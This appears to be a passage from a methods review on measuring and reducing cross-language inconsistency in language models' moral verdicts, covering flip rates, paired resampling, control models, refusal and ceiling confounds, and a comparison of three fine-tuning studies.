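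Success is also harder to measure when training makes a model's answers steadier. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 7B for agreement and tested it on mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem in each language. Agreement rose both between languages and among repeated answers in the same language. Part of the rise between languages may therefore come from less random answers, so the same-language flip rate has to be subtracted from the between-language rate both before and after training.

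### Where an agreement objective fits

Training for the same answer in every language is easiest to defend for safety. A model should refuse to help someone poison another person, whatever language the request is in, and no community loses its customs as a result. But a model that refuses consistently may still judge the care home case differently in Hindi and English, because recognising a dangerous request doesn't require it to weigh one person's claims against another's.

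An agreement objective suits moral verdicts only when, according to the earlier sorting questions, the verdict should be the same in every language. Developers should use shared labels first and add the penalty or DCO to them. When labels are missing, a vote across languages is safer if the developer discards close results and has speakers of the outvoted languages check a sample of the rest.

Where local verdicts may reasonably differ, λ should be zero and the case should keep its local labels. Even that may not preserve the local verdicts, given how far the effects of the microeconomics training spread. The developer should leave some of these cases out of training and check afterwards whether the Hindi and Korean verdicts on them have drifted towards the English ones.

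## Checking whether a reported reduction is real

Suppose a model's English and Hindi verdicts differ on 20% of test cases before fine-tuning and on 15% afterwards. The model's moral judgements may have become more consistent across the two languages, but it may also have become better at reading Hindi, started refusing the hardest cases, or benefited from a lucky training run. The flip rate alone can't show which explanation is right, so the developer has to plan comparisons that can distinguish them before training starts.

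### A before-and-after test

The test cases should be the same before and after fine-tuning and in every language, with literal translations that keep the setting and the narrator. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 English posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and then judge edited versions of the same posts. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the models judged the same unedited post again (4% to 13%). Retelling the conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. A translation that turns "I" into "she" could therefore cause more flips than the change of language does.

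The reasoning language should also stay fixed. Li and colleagues gave nine models Reddit dilemmas in English and Chinese and told them which language to reason in. Changing the reasoning language moved the share of posters a model condemned by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma. The ratio was similar with a second translator, Google Translate, so one translator's wording is unlikely to explain the result. Fine-tuning can change the reasoning language as a side effect, as MET-D did, and that change alone may make flips more or less frequent.

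The test texts should come from a source that the developer didn't train on, but many datasets share sources. Clausen and colleagues traced the vast majority of their 45 datasets back to three English ones: ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. A developer who trains on MMRB and tests on the French stories of Histoires Morales is also reusing a source, because Zhou and colleagues built MMRB's longest cases partly from Moral Stories, the English original of those French stories. MoralExceptQA and MoCa are safer choices, since Clausen and colleagues list both as independent.

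At least one test language should be absent from the fine-tuning data. If judgements become more consistent only across the languages used in fine-tuning, the model may have learned the labels separately in each.

Chance can affect the measured reduction in two places. The first is training, where the random seed determines the order of the examples, among other things. Suppose five runs with different seeds reduce the flip rate by 9, 6, 5, 1 and −2 points. A developer who trained only once could have reported any of these results. The average reduction is 3.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 9.2.

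The second is the choice of test cases. Paired resampling estimates its effect as follows, here for 500 cases in English and Hindi:

1. Draw 500 cases at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep each case's four verdicts together (two languages, before and after).
2. Calculate the fall in the flip rate for this draw.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

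If 55 of 500 cases stop flipping and 30 start, the flip rate falls by 5 points, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 8.6. Resampling the "before" and "after" results separately would give a wider interval, about 0.3 to 9.7, because it ignores that both sets of results come from the same cases. With the same percentages on MoralExceptQA's 148 scenarios, even the paired interval would run from −1.6 to 11.6, so a 5-point fall could easily be chance.

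When a dataset has several questions about one story, the developer should draw whole stories rather than individual questions, because the answers are not independent evidence. In MCLASH, for example, this applies to five verdicts on the same fire chief.

### Control models

The first control is the model before fine-tuning, tested with the same prompts and reasoning language as the fine-tuned model. Comparing the two shows whether anything changed, but not which part of the fine-tuning caused the change. To find that out, the developer needs two more models, fine-tuned in the same way on different texts. The flip rates below are invented.

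| Model | Flip rate | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24% | The prompt or the test produced the result |
| Trained on English moral texts | 21% | Moral training in English alone would do as well |
| Trained on multilingual texts without moral content | 17% | Better comprehension explains the result |
| Trained on multilingual moral texts | 15% | |

Multilingual moral training reduced flips by 9 points here, but training on texts with no moral content reduced them by 7. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better comprehension, and only about 2 points might reflect a change in moral judgement. Users benefit either way, because a model that misreads a case can't give good advice about it. But the developer would have little evidence that the training changed the model's moral judgement, and could have got most of the benefit without collecting moral labels.

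The model that Han and colleagues trained on translated general requests could serve as the non-moral control. A closer control for moral verdicts would train the model on factual questions about ordinary stories, answered "yes", "no" or "can't tell", so that it gets the same practice with a three-way choice.

Matching the amount of training across languages requires counting tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) as well as examples. The average situation in MCLASH is 2,826 tokens long in Hindi and 659 in English, so a Hindi training set can contain about four times as many tokens as an English one with the same number of examples. The developer should report the number of examples and the number of tokens for each language.

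Zhou and colleagues provide another kind of control by training on wrong labels. After training in Indonesian, accuracy on sentence-length Vietnamese cases was 20 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones. If both runs used the same texts, practice in reading Indonesian can't explain the difference. The non-moral control is still needed, though, because training on correct labels rewards both careful reading and good judgement.

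Li and colleagues found that their models kept nearly the same moral priorities in all language conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88) but changed how severely they judged. A developer could therefore try to reduce flips without any training, by slightly lowering the probability at which the original model's answer in Chinese counts as condemnation. The developer should choose the new threshold on separate cases. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it removes more flips than this adjustment.

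### Fewer flips without better judgement

A model that answers "ambiguous" to everything never flips between languages, and training can also reduce flips by making a model stricter. If a model's verdicts in two languages are unrelated, and it goes from condemning half the cases in each language to condemning 90%, the verdicts will differ on 18% of cases instead of 50%. The share of each verdict reveals this shift, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stays at zero.

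Refusals can also make a reduction appear where there is none. Suppose a model flips on 60 of 400 cases, or 15%. After training it refuses 40 cases, including 30 of those that used to flip, and judges the rest exactly as before. Its flip rate among answered cases is now 30 out of 360, or 8%, although no verdict has improved. Comparing only the cases it answered both times, in both languages, gives 8% before and after. Refusals vary between runs, so the developer has to match these cases again for every run. Leteno and colleagues found only a 1% overlap between runs in the stories that LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct refused.

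When scores are near the ceiling, there is little inconsistency to reduce. LLaMA already chose the moral action in over 97% of the stories it answered in each language, so its choices could have differed on at most 5% of them. A drop to 2% would be weak evidence of greater consistency on harder dilemmas. In the Reddit experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, especially those where the model blamed nobody. Dataset makers tend to remove such cases, as MMRB's did.

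Convergence on English is harder to detect. A falling score on labels from Chinese speakers is a warning sign, but the score can also rise when a model converges on English. Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that they generally scored highest in English, even on judgements that came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language. If a model's English verdicts match the Chinese labels better than its Chinese verdicts do, copying the English verdicts into Chinese will raise the Chinese score. The developer should therefore check which verdict remains when a flip disappears. If 20 flips disappear and the model now gives its old English verdict in 18 of them, it has mostly converged on English, even if its score on the Chinese labels rose.

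A model's judgements may also be consistent only in the format used for training. On 1,200 original and edited posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared structured prompts that differed in details such as whether the explanation came before the verdict. Two such prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, though unstable cases are probably overrepresented because the sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. Answers to value surveys also depend on format. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), five models answered 180 survey questions with the answer options in ascending or descending order, and in numbers or words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

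Allowing a neutral answer can also change the results. Khan and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which models had to choose between two outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The earlier study's main findings didn't hold up when models could choose a neutral answer. Evaluators should therefore test a trained model both with and without "ambiguous" as an option, and also test its free-form advice, since that is what users ask for.

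Finally, fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability. A model that understands less Hindi than before may give a default verdict and so flip less often. Testing general knowledge in every language before and after fine-tuning would reveal this loss, which an English test such as MMLU could miss. Questions about local life, like those on which Han's aligned models lost accuracy, would show whether the training also removed local knowledge.

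### When zero flips is the wrong target

Suppose an English-speaking community and a Hindi-speaking community each judge the same 100 cases as acceptable or not, and they disagree on 20. A model that follows each community in its own language must flip its verdict between languages on exactly those 20. If training reduces its flips to 2, the model gives the same verdict in both languages on at least 18 of the disputed cases, and each of those verdicts contradicts one of the communities.

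The table shows one way this could happen, assuming that the model is right whenever it gives the same verdict twice on a shared case and that its flips on disputed cases are in the right direction.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on the 80 shared cases | 12 | 0 |
| Flips on the 20 disputed cases | 14 | 2 |
| Flip rate | 26% | 2% |
| Verdicts that contradict the local majority | 18 | 18 |

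Before training, the model contradicts a community 18 times, once on each of the 12 shared cases where it flips and once on each of the 6 disputed cases where it doesn't. After training, it still contradicts a community 18 times, all on disputed cases. The flip rate has fallen by 24 points, but the model agrees with the two communities no more often than before.

This may still be progress, because the training has removed all the mistakes on cases where everyone agrees, and those are hard to defend. The developer may also have wanted a single verdict if some of the disputed cases involve serious harm. But if the model now gives the English verdict in all 18, only Hindi speakers get verdicts that conflict with their local view. The developer should therefore report flips on shared and disputed cases separately. The target should be zero flips on shared cases and agreement with the local view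 on disputed ones, except where the developer has decided in advance to override that view.

Sorting the cases requires far more than three judges per language. With fewer, many cases will be labelled "disputed" only because of which judges were sampled. The cases should also cover several subjects. Khan and colleagues found that a model's match with a culture on some dimensions poorly predicted its match on others, so success with family duties doesn't establish success with religious duties, for example.

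### How the existing studies compare

The table applies these checks to three studies that fine-tuned models on moral cases available in several languages. "English-only training" means the study trained a model only on English moral texts.

| Check | Zhou and colleagues | Leteno and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases across languages | Yes | Yes, adapted | Partly |
| Flip rate before and after | No | No | No |
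| Several training runs | No | Five | No |
| Test texts from another source | No | No | Yes |
| Test language absent from training | Yes | No | One model |
| English-only training | Yes | Yes, tested in English | One model |
| Multilingual non-moral training | No | No | No |
| Wrong or reversed labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second test format | No | No | Yes |
| Refusals | No | Untrained model only | No |
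| General ability | No | MMLU | No |

Leteno and colleagues guard best against chance results, with five runs and 3,500 held-out stories, but those stories come from the same collection as the training pairs. Lee and colleagues chose the best test texts. They also trained a version of Qwen3-4B without filtering, which is another useful control. It scored 66.9 on MoralExceptQA, within about a point of both MET-D and the untrained model given the same grounds. Without repeated training runs, differences this small can't show that either kind of training helped.

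Zhou et al. and Lee et al. could add the missing flip rates without retraining any models, because calculating their scores already required a verdict on every case in every language. Adding the non-moral control would take at least one more training run per model.
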